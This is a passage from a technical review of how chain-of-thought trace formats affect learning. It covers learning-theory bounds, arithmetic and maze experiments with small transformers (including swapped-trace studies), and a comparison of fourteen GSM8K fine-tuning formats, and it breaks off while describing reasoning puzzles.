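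A trace can multiply the secret values in pairs. If the secret positions are 2, 5, 7 and 11, the trace gives the product of values 2 and 5, the product of values 7 and 11, and then the product of those two results. To learn the first step among 64 values, the model has to find one pair out of 2,016. The product of the right pair matches the written result on every example, while the product of a wrong pair matches only about half the time, so the right pair stands out in the gradient. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient step, given somewhat more than d² examples, where d here is the number of input values. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps as input, as in supervised fine-tuning.

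In an experiment with 64 values and 32 secret positions, the model trained on answers stayed at chance, while the one trained on correct steps solved the problem. A third model was trained to produce the correct steps but worked from its own earlier outputs. Its final answers also stayed at chance, because an error early in the trace made everything after it unreliable.

This contrast depends on specific assumptions. The researchers built multiplication of pairs into the transformer, so it only had to learn which positions to combine. The impossibility result assumes that an adversary chooses the errors in the gradient, and it covers only methods that learn from averaged gradients. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, finds the secret positions quickly from answers alone. Still, the parity example shows that a trace can make a rule easier to find even when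 the answers alone are enough to identify the rule.

### Applying the theory to formats

In Prasad and colleagues' filler format, the same stock sentence comes before every answer. Every hypothesis would produce that sentence, so the traces can't help distinguish between hypotheses, and the CoT information is exactly what the answers alone provide. Altabaa and colleagues prove this more generally for any trace that varies independently of the rule for producing answers. On this account, a student should learn no more from an answer with filler than from the answer alone. Any benefit would have to come from something else, such as the extra computation the added tokens allow.

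A trace that shows the steps can distinguish between rules that happen to give the same answer. One student might learn to add half of April's sales to April's sales, and another might learn to add 24. Both get 72 for the clip problem, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. The single equation 48 + 48/2 does, because the second student would write 48 + 24. The line of the executed program that divides April's sales by 2 also distinguishes them.

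In this theory, a longer trace helps only if the extra text rules out more hypotheses. Most of the later text in the repeated-checking format follows from earlier steps, so it should rule out few more. The theory's prediction for distractors is less clear. The correct arithmetic in a solution about apple pies may teach something about calculation, but it doesn't show how to set up the clip problem. To rank the remaining formats, we would need to know which wrong rules a student is likely to learn, and nobody has measured that for a large language model.

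### Where real fine-tuning breaks the assumptions

The guarantees for training on traces require that some hypothesis in the class reproduces every trace and answer exactly. Without that assumption, training on traces can make learning worse. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class in which some hypothesis gets every answer right but none can reproduce the traces. A learner that minimises errors in the full output has no guarantee in this case, while one that ignores the traces learns normally.

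Prose explanations are close to this case because the same step has many correct wordings. If we counted every difference in wording as an error, nearly every student, good or bad, would have a trace error close to 100%. A usable version of CoT information for prose would have to treat two wordings of one step as the same.

The bounds are also far too loose to predict results for real models. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Even if every trace ruled out each wrong hypothesis with probability one half, the formula would require 16 billion examples, while the students in the fourteen-format comparison trained on about 7,000. The formula applies to a learner that may choose any hypothesis that fits the examples, whereas pre-training makes some hypotheses far more likely than others. A bound based on the description length of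 the correct rule, instead of the size of the class, can require far fewer examples.

The results about length are also weaker when the class is finite. Joshi and colleagues prove that for a finite class F of generators, on the order of ln|F| examples are enough, with or without traces and whatever the value of T. Any model stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, but ln|F| may be so large that the bound is useless in practice.

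In all these theorems, ε is the error on new problems from the training distribution. A format could therefore reduce ε quickly and still leave a student model that fails on problems with larger numbers or in another subject.

### Theory for longer and different problems

The definition of CoT information extends naturally to a different test distribution. In an appendix, Altabaa and colleagues draw the training problems from one distribution, $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$, and identify the bad hypotheses by their errors on another, $D_{\mathrm{test}}$:

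$$I_{D_{\mathrm{tr}} \to D_{\mathrm{test}}}(\varepsilon; H) = \inf_{h \,:\, P_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{test}}}[h^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x) \neq h_\star^{\mathrm{e2e}}(x)] > \varepsilon} -\ln P_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{tr}}}\left[h(x) = h_\star(x)\right]$$

Here h(x) stands for the trace and answer together, and the form of the sample-complexity formula stays the same. Suppose a rule gives the right answer to every training problem but fails on larger numbers. No number of training answers can rule it out. But if its traces differ from the correct ones on half the training problems, five correct traces are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence.

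In this setting, the information is no longer guaranteed to be at least ε. If two rules produce identical traces in a given format on every training problem, the information is zero and more data won't help. For finite automata, the paper proves that traces of strings long enough to reach every relevant state identify the machine's transitions, so the learner can handle test strings of any length.

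Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, study problems that combine familiar steps in new ways. The model has seen examples of each kind of step but never the full chain. Let the chain have T steps of k tokens each. Their main bound is

$$R_{\mathrm{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the model's average loss per token on step i when all earlier steps are correct, $R_{\mathrm{chain}}$ is its loss on the final answer when it works from its own steps, and B is a cap on the loss for one token. The bound is informative only if the step losses add up to less than (ln 2)/k. To meet this condition with nine steps of 20 tokens each, the model must give the correct token a probability of about 99.6% on average.

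If the steps in the test problems also differ from those in training, a further term for each step measures the mismatch. The accompanying experiments suggest that this term matters. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on problems that apply three operations in a row to a string of symbols, such as reversing or rotating it, and then tested on longer chains. The last column below is the accuracy per step that would produce the observed score if errors at each step were independent and every error made the final answer wrong.

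| Steps in test problem | Trained on answers | Trained on traces | Implied accuracy per step, with traces |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 75.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 11.0% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 79.3% | 97.5% |

Traces help a great deal on the longer problems. But if each step had stayed as reliable as in the three-step problems, the model would have scored 98% on nine-step problems instead of 79%. The individual steps apparently became harder, probably because the model had never seen such long lists of remaining operations.

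Liang and colleagues also compared a full trace format, in which every step restates the current string and the remaining operations, with a reduced format that omits this bookkeeping. They restricted one operation at a time to single-step problems during training. On three-step problems, the two formats scored nearly the same, 96.9% for the full format and 95.6% for the reduced one. On seven-step problems, which were longer than any in training, the scores were 85.4% and 67.6%. The reduced format's results varied widely between runs, but the pattern fits the theory, in which each step must contain everything the next one needs.

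A model may also have to reason for more steps than any training trace contained. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a case that can largely be solved exactly. A simplified attention model is trained on traces of gradient descent to predict the next step. Each trace solves a linear regression problem with D unknown weights. With M training problems and K steps per trace, the model learns the full procedure if M(K − 1) is greater than D and each problem has more than D data points. It can then continue correctly beyond K steps. Longer traces can therefore replace a greater variety of problems. For 100 unknown weights, 101 problems with two-step traces are enough, as are 26 problems with five-step traces.

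Below that threshold, the model's errors add up at a steady rate with each step. With fewer data points per problem, there is also a middle range where more trace data makes long reasoning worse. In this range, the model has learned to build on its previous estimate but not yet to correct it, so each step multiplies the existing error. Adding even more data makes long reasoning stable again. The researchers suggest this could explain why Ren and colleagues saw performance fall and then recover during fine-tuning on long traces, although regression differs greatly from written mathematics.

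A model can also learn reasoning that extends to longer problems without worked traces, by training on final answers alone. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer received rewards only for correct final answers, on problems that needed at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including some that needed eleven. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) shows, through theory and experiments, that letting a model reason for longer during answer-only training can keep improving its out-of-distribution results after its in-distribution accuracy has stopped rising.

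## Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic and mazes

The theorems describe idealised learners and are difficult to test on large language models, because it is hard to know exactly what those models learned in pre-training. Many researchers therefore take a small transformer with random parameters and train it on one task. A program generates every problem and trace, so the researchers know all of the model's training data. They can choose test problems that differ from the training problems in exactly one way, and they can check each step the model writes. Small models also need little enough compute that researchers can repeat the training with many formats. However, a model with ten million parameters and no knowledge of language may respond to a format differently from one with billions.

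### One sum in three formats

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits, with each digit as a separate token. They wrote the same sums in several formats, including these three:

- Plain: 128+367=495.
- Reversed: 128+367=594, with the units digit of the answer first.
- Short scratchpad: "A->5, C->1", then "A->9, C->0", then "A->4, C->0", and finally 495. A is the answer digit for one column, and C is the carry.

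In the plain format, the first token of the answer is the hundreds digit, 4. The model can't get this digit from the hundreds column alone, because the columns to the right might produce a carry. If the second number were 372 instead of 367, the hundreds digit would be 5. The model therefore has to use all six input digits before it writes anything.

In the reversed format, the first token depends only on 8 and 7. The second depends on 2, 6 and the carry from the first column. The carry isn't written out, but the model can work it out from the previous column, since 8 and 7 can only give a 5 if there is a carry. In the scratchpad, the carry is written out, so the model only has to read it.

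These differences had a large effect on learning. With 10,000 training sums in the plain format, the model reached just over 85% accuracy. With the reversed format, it went from failing at addition to near-perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 sums. It needed 2,000 sums to reach perfect accuracy with the short scratchpad, and 1,000 with a more detailed one that spelled out calculations such as "2+6+1=9". But Lee and colleagues note that a scratchpad may not be the most efficient format per token.

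A scratchpad can also contain a step that is too hard. Lee and colleagues compared two detailed scratchpads for subtractions such as 128 − 367. One subtracts column by column and combines the results at the end, here as −300 + 61 = −239. The other first decides which number is larger and swaps them if necessary. Models trained on the second did much worse. Most of their errors came from the comparison, while the later steps were correct. The comparison can depend on several digits at once, as can the first digit of a plain sum.

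The same problem appears in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026), which covers all four arithmetic operations. The original division scratchpad relied on guessing large multiples of the divisor. Kasliwal replaced it with school long division, which for 936 ÷ 4 divides 9, then 13, then 16, carrying each remainder forward. Accuracy on division by single-digit numbers rose from 4.0% to 86.7%. The new model was also trained on the operations in stages, from addition up to division, so the gain can't be attributed to the format alone.

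The model still failed to multiply longer numbers. It usually got the partial products right, but then had to sum as many as nine of them in one scratchpad step. Kasliwal's results also show how much small models depend on details other than format. With the scratchpads unchanged, accuracy across the four operations fell from 40% to 1% when each training block held a single problem and was 83% empty.

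A scratchpad can speed up learning without making a model learn in the order the written method suggests. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained models to add four numbers. Learning this took about 60,000 training iterations without a scratchpad, 10,000 with one that grouped the digits by place value, and 1,000 with one that also aggregated the groups before the final answer. Neither scratchpad made the models master the digits in the usual order, from the units up.

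### Numbers longer than those in training

When Lee and colleagues left half of all three-digit numbers out of the training data, the model trained on reversed answers still added the missing numbers almost perfectly, so it had not simply memorised the sums. But it struggled with numbers longer than those in training, and with numbers of a length left out from the middle of the training range.

More recent experiments found the same weakness. Kasliwal's model, which did well on division, scored 0.00% on problems with unfamiliar four-digit numbers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a network that compresses the text it has read into a fixed-size state, to add five-digit numbers. The model reached perfect accuracy with both plain and reversed answers but had little or no success with longer numbers. Reversing the digits makes addition easier to learn but doesn't ensure that the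 model learns a method that works at every length.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an early explanation. They wrote programs in a restricted language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. Counting from one number to another meets these conditions. A model trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on sequences of 100.

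Addition is harder in this language because the program has to find the matching digits of two long numbers. Zhou and colleagues added index hints, markers that let the model match up the digits, and changed other details of the format. These changes produced the first strong results on longer sums from a transformer trained from scratch. Zhou and colleagues also designed a scratchpad that made an easy task, finding the most frequent symbol in a list, harder to generalise. Extra steps can therefore hurt if they are difficult for a transformer. In 2024 Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed the inductive scratchpad, in which each step depends only on the question and the previous state, so a long calculation repeats one short operation.

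Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, identified two obstacles in long traces. The model has to find the right place in the text and the latest value of something that has changed many times. They addressed the first with signposts, which are unique labels attached to the items in the input and repeated in the trace. They addressed the second by recording only changes of value, so the model can recover the current value by counting the changes.

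The parity task, determining whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, shows how this works. For 1101, the trace is "even, odd, even, odd", starting at even and switching once for each 1. The model only has to compare the number of words written so far with the number of 1s in the input, without tracking which digit it has reached.

Kraus and colleagues trained 25-million-parameter models on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 60. On parity, the value-change format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary trace failed. When the task was to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, signposts worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results. The results come from the three best random seeds for each format, chosen partly by their performance on longer inputs, so they show what a format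 makes possible more than what a typical training run achieves.

Position labels don't fully solve the problem. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also found that performance on plain-text addition dropped sharply beyond the training lengths, and that labelling the digits by column extended the range. The paper attributes most of this gain to the structure of the labels, which constrains how a model can extend its training examples, rather than to the model learning the rule of addition. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model improved on longer inputs after fine-tuning on traces that copy the values needed for each step next to it. This fits Liang and colleagues' finding that removing such bookkeeping from a trace hurt performance most on problems longer than those in training.

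Lee and colleagues also trained models on short scratchpads with random digits or carries in place of the correct ones. These models needed more examples, but with enough data they reached full accuracy on the final answers. The content of the trace therefore mattered less than would be expected, given that all of these formats work by making the next token easier to compute from the text before it.

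### Mazes with the wrong traces

Valmeekam and colleagues went much further, replacing every trace with one for a different problem. Each problem is a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and the answer is a plan, a list of moves from the start to the goal that doesn't cross a wall. They took the architecture of a small Qwen model, initialized it with random parameters, and trained it on 500,000 mazes. With a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, the model had about 380 million parameters.

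The traces record the steps of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. For every cell it reaches, A* stores the number of steps from the start, g, and an estimate of the distance to the goal that ignores walls, h. It repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest g + h from an open list, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the list. Suppose the start is at (2, 3), the goal is at (4, 3), and the only other free cells nearby are (3, 3) and (2, 4). The trace is:

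```
create 2 3 c0 c2
close 2 3 c0 c2
create 3 3 c1 c1
create 2 4 c1 c3
close 3 3 c1 c1
create 4 3 c2 c0
close 4 3 c2 c0
```

Each line gives an operation, the coordinates of a cell, and then g and h. The search never explores from (2, 4), because its total of 4 is higher than the other cells' total of 2.

A validator program replays the trace and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed or if the search enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't adjacent, closes a cell that is not on the open list or does not have the lowest total, or never closes the goal. A separate check tests whether the plan works.

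In the swapped condition, the mazes and plans stay the same, but each maze comes with the trace of another maze. The model learns to write a well-formed search of a different maze and then a plan for the one it was given. At test time, the validator rejected every trace the swapped models wrote.

Their plans were still at least as good. One training set used Wilson's algorithm, which generates mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells. On new mazes of this kind, the model trained on correct traces solved 79.9% and the model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%.

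The other training set followed Searchformer, an earlier project on transformers and A*. Its mazes have randomly placed walls in 30% to 50% of their cells and can contain loops. The table shows the share of mazes solved by models trained on this set, including a second pair that started from different random parameters.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Correct, second run | Swapped, second run |
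|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random walls (as in training) | 56.2% | 89.1% | 64.9% | 86.8% |
| Caves carved by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% | 66.3% | 87.8% |
| Kruskal's algorithm, no loops | 44.6% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 54.9% |
| Wilson's algorithm, no loops | 40.8% | 45.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
| Depth-first search, no loops | 19.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The swapped model did better on every type of maze in both runs. Its advantage on caves shrank from 33 points in the first run to 21 in the second, so the exact sizes of the advantages are uncertain, but their direction seems reliable. A different random pairing of traces with mazes gave similar results.

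In runs with 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping only some of the traces led to lower accuracy than swapping all or none of them. Models with a quarter, half and three-quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the training data matters more than whether the traces mean anything for the problem.

The U shape may also arise because a model trained on a mixture has to learn two skills, reading the plan off a relevant trace and finding it without one, and gets fewer examples of each. With half the traces swapped, it has only 25,000 examples for learning to use a correct trace. Training a model on those 25,000 examples alone would show how much of the dip comes from having less data. The dip didn't last after further training with reinforcement learning. The three mixed models then solved 82.5%, 87.9% and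 91.2%, and the one with the most swapped traces scored highest. Only 13.2% of that model's correct plans came with a valid trace.

### What a swapped trace can still provide

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model must solve, but it adds many tokens between the maze and the plan. While writing them, the model can work on the actual maze in its internal activations, and later tokens can use the results. The trace can therefore allow more parallel computation, but not the long serial calculation that a correct trace allows. A long chain of dependent steps would have to pass its results through the written tokens, which carry no information about the right maze.

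Swapped traces also contain information that is true of mazes in general. In each trace, new cells are next to the cell just closed, g rises by one with each step, and h shrinks as the search approaches the goal. From thousands of such lines, a model can learn how coordinates and legal moves work, which it also needs to write a plan. The theorem that a trace independent of the correct rule adds no information doesn't apply here, since A* generated the swapped traces too.

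An earlier version of the study used 50,000 mazes and somewhat shorter training. In that version, a model trained on plans alone solved 4.0% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on correct traces and 51.6% for one trained on swapped traces. The gain from swapped traces could come from extra computation, general information or both. Training on traces of meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these two explanations.

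Neither explains why swapped traces would do better than correct ones. A likely reason is that correct traces are harder to write. The correct-trace model has to carry out a long search of an unfamiliar maze without error, while the swapped model can write any trace typical of its training data. The errors fit this account. Among models trained on Wilson mazes, 35.8% of the correct-trace model's responses contained a malformed line, compared with 10.1% of the swapped model's. For the random-wall training set, the figures were 31.1% and 4.5%.

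A companion study, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), gives a more extreme example. Valmeekam and colleagues report that a model trained on correct Wilson traces solved only five of 100 test grids where the start and goal lay in open space. Many of its traces exceeded the 32,000-token limit before it could write a plan. A swapped model should be less prone to this failure because its trace length need not depend on the maze.

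The advantage disappeared when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. The table gives the share of test mazes solved.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
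| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The model fine-tuned on swapped traces did worse than the one fine-tuned on correct traces on all five types, and worse than the one fine-tuned without traces on four. It still did far better than Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes, so Valmeekam and colleagues present these preliminary results as a sign that their findings may extend to pretrained models. But fine-tuning on plans alone produced the same improvement, so the swapped traces contributed little or nothing. They also note that Qwen may have seen maze problems in pre-training and may only have needed to learn the answer format.

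In *Position*, the same research group (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should not read intermediate tokens as a record of a model's thinking, but it explicitly leaves open how the tokens help the model. The maze results support that argument well, since the swapped models solved most of their mazes while writing about different ones.

### The same test on word problems

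In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, who include two of the maze researchers, later repeated the swap on a task where the answer is a single number. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program called iGSM. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and of organs in each manatee, then ask for the total number of organs. The trace defines and calculates one quantity per sentence, and a checker verifies the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

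The training problems needed at most 15 operations, while the out-of-distribution tests needed 20 to 23. Besides swapping traces, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of some traces and left the rest intact.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
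| First 21% of tokens scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 29% of tokens scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| All tokens scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace and scored 81.7%, lower than the model with no trace. Most of the problems it solved were short. It solved nearly all of those with up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. On problems longer than those in training, it did little better than always answering zero. Giving each problem a trace from another problem with the same number of operations made almost no difference.

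These results are evidence against the idea that a regular form is what helps. The swapped traces had a regular form but the wrong content. The partly scrambled traces were irregular, but they kept the problem's own names and numbers and ended with several readable steps. The model trained on traces with 29% of the tokens scrambled solved 43.5% of the 20-operation problems, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 16.5%. But relevant content in an unreadable order was not enough, since scrambling the whole trace gave the worst results.

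The experiment also supports part of the maze study's argument, that a trace can help a model reach the answer without being a valid derivation of it. None of the traces from the partly scrambled models passed the checker, yet one of these models matched the answer accuracy of the model trained on correct traces. The model trained on correct traces also produced invalid traces, mostly on long problems. At 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations.

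The two tasks may differ because their answers differ in length. A maze plan is a long series of moves, so a model that gets nothing useful from its trace can still work out the route as it writes the plan, using each move to help choose the next. In iGSM, the answer is one number, so a model with an irrelevant trace has to do the whole calculation internally before writing the answer. If this is right, swapped traces should lose most of their advantage in a maze task where the answer is only the length of the shortest path.

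## Fine-tuning on the same maths problems in fourteen formats

The maze results changed when the model was pretrained, so findings from models trained from scratch may not carry over to fine-tuning. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the GSM8K problems in each of the fourteen formats, then gave every fine-tuned model the same six tests.

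### What the tests change

The in-distribution test is GSM8K's own test set of 1,319 problems. The other five tests alter GSM8K problems in three different ways.

Three of them come from *GSM-Symbolic*, for which Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the test problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers. They kept the numbers close to the original range to test reasoning more than arithmetic. The two harder versions also add clauses that change the answer, one in the first version and two in the second. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The second also gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, so it costs $18.

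The fourth test, GSM-IC, adds a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The added sentence gives her mother's monthly rent as $10. Codex subtracted the rent and answered $66 instead of $76.

The fifth, GSM-Hard, makes the arithmetic harder. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) created it by replacing one number in each GSM8K test problem with a random whole number of up to seven digits.

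Prasad and colleagues combine the five scores into one out-of-distribution score with a geometric mean:

$$s_{\mathrm{OOD}} = (s_1 \, s_2 \, s_3 \, s_4 \, s_5)^{1/5}$$

This mean depends on ratios, so going from 5% to 10% on one test raises it as much as going from 40% to 80% on another.

### Accuracy by format

The table gives the 4-billion-parameter student's scores. It leaves out the three formats with distractors, all of which did worse than plain short prose.

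| Format | GSM8K test | Five altered tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bare answer | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Filler text | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| One equation | 44.6% | 19.2% |
| Short prose | 59.0% | 29.0% |
| Critical thinking | 63.8% | 33.7% |
| Plan and solve | 64.8% | 34.3% |
| Simulated program | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| Gemini prose | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Free prose | 67.5% | 38.2% |
| Repeated checking | 67.6% | 40.1% |
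| Executed program | 62.8% | 43.4% |

Even a very short trace helps a lot. On the GSM8K test, a student that writes a single equation scores 30 points more than one that writes only the answer. Short prose adds another 14 points.

Filler text adds almost nothing. Its gain of 1.5 points on the GSM8K test is about what chance could produce with 1,319 problems. About half of its small gain on the altered tests comes from GSM-IC, where the score is 48.6% with filler and 34.6% with bare answers. The smaller student does worse with filler on that test, scoring 7.1% with it and 17.6% without. These results fit the prediction from learning theory that filler shouldn't help. They are weaker evidence against the idea that traces help by allowing more computation, because the filler is only 14 tokens long.

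Among the longer formats, extra length does little to raise scores. Gemini prose is almost three times as long as free prose and comes from a stronger teacher, yet it scores lower on both measures. Repeated checking is two and a half times as long as free prose, but it only matches free prose on the GSM8K test and beats it by about 2 points on the altered problems. Prasad and colleagues report one score per format, without error bars. For a score near 65% on the GSM8K test, sampling error alone is about 2.6 points either way, and another training run could shift the scores further, so the order of the best prose formats is uncertain.

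The executed program, the only format that uses an interpreter, ranks seventh of the fourteen formats on the GSM8K test and first on the altered tests. The other thirteen, including those with distractors, rank in the same order on both, except that the simulated program ties with plan and solve on the GSM8K test. So when the student does its own arithmetic, the GSM8K test is a good guide to which format will do best on the altered tests.

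### Where executed programs gain and lose

The scores on the individual tests show where the executed program gets its lead.

| Test | Executed program | Simulated program | Free prose | Repeated checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 62.8% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| New names and numbers | 63.6% | 53.8% | 56.8% | 61.4% |
| One added clause | 48.2% | 39.7% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Two added clauses | 18.8% | 15.1% | 16.4% | 19.2% |
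| Irrelevant sentence (GSM-IC) | 63.3% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Large numbers (GSM-Hard) | 42.2% | 26.2% | 26.5% | 26.2% |

The largest gain is on GSM-Hard, where the executed program scores about 16 points higher than any of the other three. On problems with irrelevant sentences, it scores 15 points lower than free prose.

The overall ranking therefore depends on which tests go into the average. Without GSM-Hard, the geometric mean of the other four is 43.7% for executed programs and 44.6% for repeated checking, so executed programs lose their lead. If GSM-IC is left out instead, their lead grows, to 39.5% against 33.9%. On just the three tests with new names and numbers, executed programs are slightly ahead, with 38.6% against 36.9%.

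The 1-billion-parameter student shows a similar pattern at much lower accuracy. On the GSM8K test, repeated checking scores highest at 22.6%, and executed programs score 20.2%. On GSM-Hard, executed programs score 10.7%, about twice the score of the next best format. On GSM-IC, they score 38.3%, and only bare answers and filler do worse.

### How much the interpreter contributes

The simulated program is the most useful comparison because it uses similar code without an interpreter. It scores 2 points more than the executed program on the GSM8K test, 10 points less when the names and numbers change, and 16 points less on GSM-Hard. Writing code evidently isn't enough to produce the lead, and much of the benefit appears to come from the interpreter.

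The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two students trained on different outputs and the executed-program student trained on fewer problems. Running the simulated-program student's code through an interpreter would separate the effect of training from the effect of execution.

Earlier experiments with prompted models found similar results. Gao and colleagues gave Codex worked examples and had it write programs for GSM8K problems. It solved 72.0% when an interpreter ran the programs, but only 23.2% when it had to state the result itself. This test was harder than Prasad and colleagues' simulated format because Codex gave the answer straight after the code, without tracing the values line by line. *To CoT or not to CoT?* tested models without an interpreter, both with and without tracing. Models generally needed to trace a program's steps to do well, and running the program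 in an interpreter worked better still in most settings.

Arithmetic errors also explain most of the drop in accuracy on problems with large numbers. When Codex reasoned in prose, its accuracy fell from 65.6% on the original problems to 23.1% on GSM-Hard. When it wrote programs that were then executed, its accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues compared 25 of its prose solutions on GSM-Hard with its solutions to the original versions of the same problems. In 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical, so the larger number had mainly caused calculation errors.

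The way the program is written also matters. When Gao and colleagues wrote each program in their examples as a single expression, Codex's score dropped from 72.0% to 47.8%, even though the interpreter still did all the arithmetic. Intermediate steps seem to help a model set up a calculation as well as carry it out.

GSM-Hard may exaggerate the advantage of programs, because programs produced most of its answer key. For each problem that Codex had solved, Gao and colleagues reran its program with the new number. They sampled again for the problems Codex had not solved, and worked out the last 50 answers by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct. But a random number can make a story impossible. In one problem, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, and in the altered version 9,318,738 of them are red. Following the original method gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. A program returns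 this number, while a student writing prose might try to make sense of the story.

Other features of the test may put programs at a disadvantage. The executed-program student falls from 62.8% on the original problems to 42.2% on GSM-Hard, although a correct program should work for numbers of any size. One possible cause is the int() at the end of programs like the one for the clip problem. In another altered problem, each pair of contact lenses costs $109,028.80, and a program ending in int() would return 109,028. Nobody has reported how many of the student's errors have this cause.

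### Irrelevant sentences and familiar problems

The two program formats have almost the same score on GSM-IC, 63.3% and 63.4%, so the interpreter neither causes nor fixes the weakness. If a program includes a step for Lucy's mother's rent, Python will run that step correctly and still return the wrong balance. Programs are not unusually weak, since short prose, Gemini prose, critical thinking, and plan and solve score between 67% and 72%. Only free prose and repeated checking reach 78%.

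Earlier tests found a similar difference in models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Codex kept 76% of its original accuracy when it reasoned in prose and 66% when it wrote programs. On problems that needed more than two steps, it scored 70.8% with prose and 47.4% with programs.

A more serious problem with testing these students on GSM-IC is that Shi and colleagues built it from 100 problems in the GSM8K training set, which also supplied the students' training problems. The added sentence never changes the answer, so a student that remembers the original solution can repeat it. The smaller student seems to have done this. After training on short prose with two distractors, it scored 79.0% on GSM-IC but only 10.5% on the GSM8K test. The original problems were also fairly easy, which accounts for some of the difference, but a gap this large is hard to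 explain without memorisation.

Prasad and colleagues also used only the multi-step part of GSM-IC, whose 5,000 problems are variations on about 40 originals. If each original has a similar number of variations, the 15-point gap between free prose and executed programs is equivalent to about six originals. The smaller student also doesn't reproduce the high score for free prose, scoring 44.7% with that format, 59.6% with simulated programs and 74.9% with plan and solve. The reversal on irrelevant sentences is therefore much less certain than the lead on large numbers.

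Training on problems with irrelevant information might also change the result. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance in and out of distribution. The GSM8K students' training was not designed to teach them which information to ignore.

### Algorithmic and cognitive puzzles

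To see whether the results extend beyond word problems, Prasad and colleagues turned to a library that Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, built from more than 100 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty. They trained the 4-billion-parameter student on two groups of easy puzzles:

- Algorithmic: converting numbers between bases, counting the legs in a collection of animals, and rotating a grid of numbers.
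- Cognitive: tracking the colours on a rotating cube, continuing number sequences, and counting rectangles.

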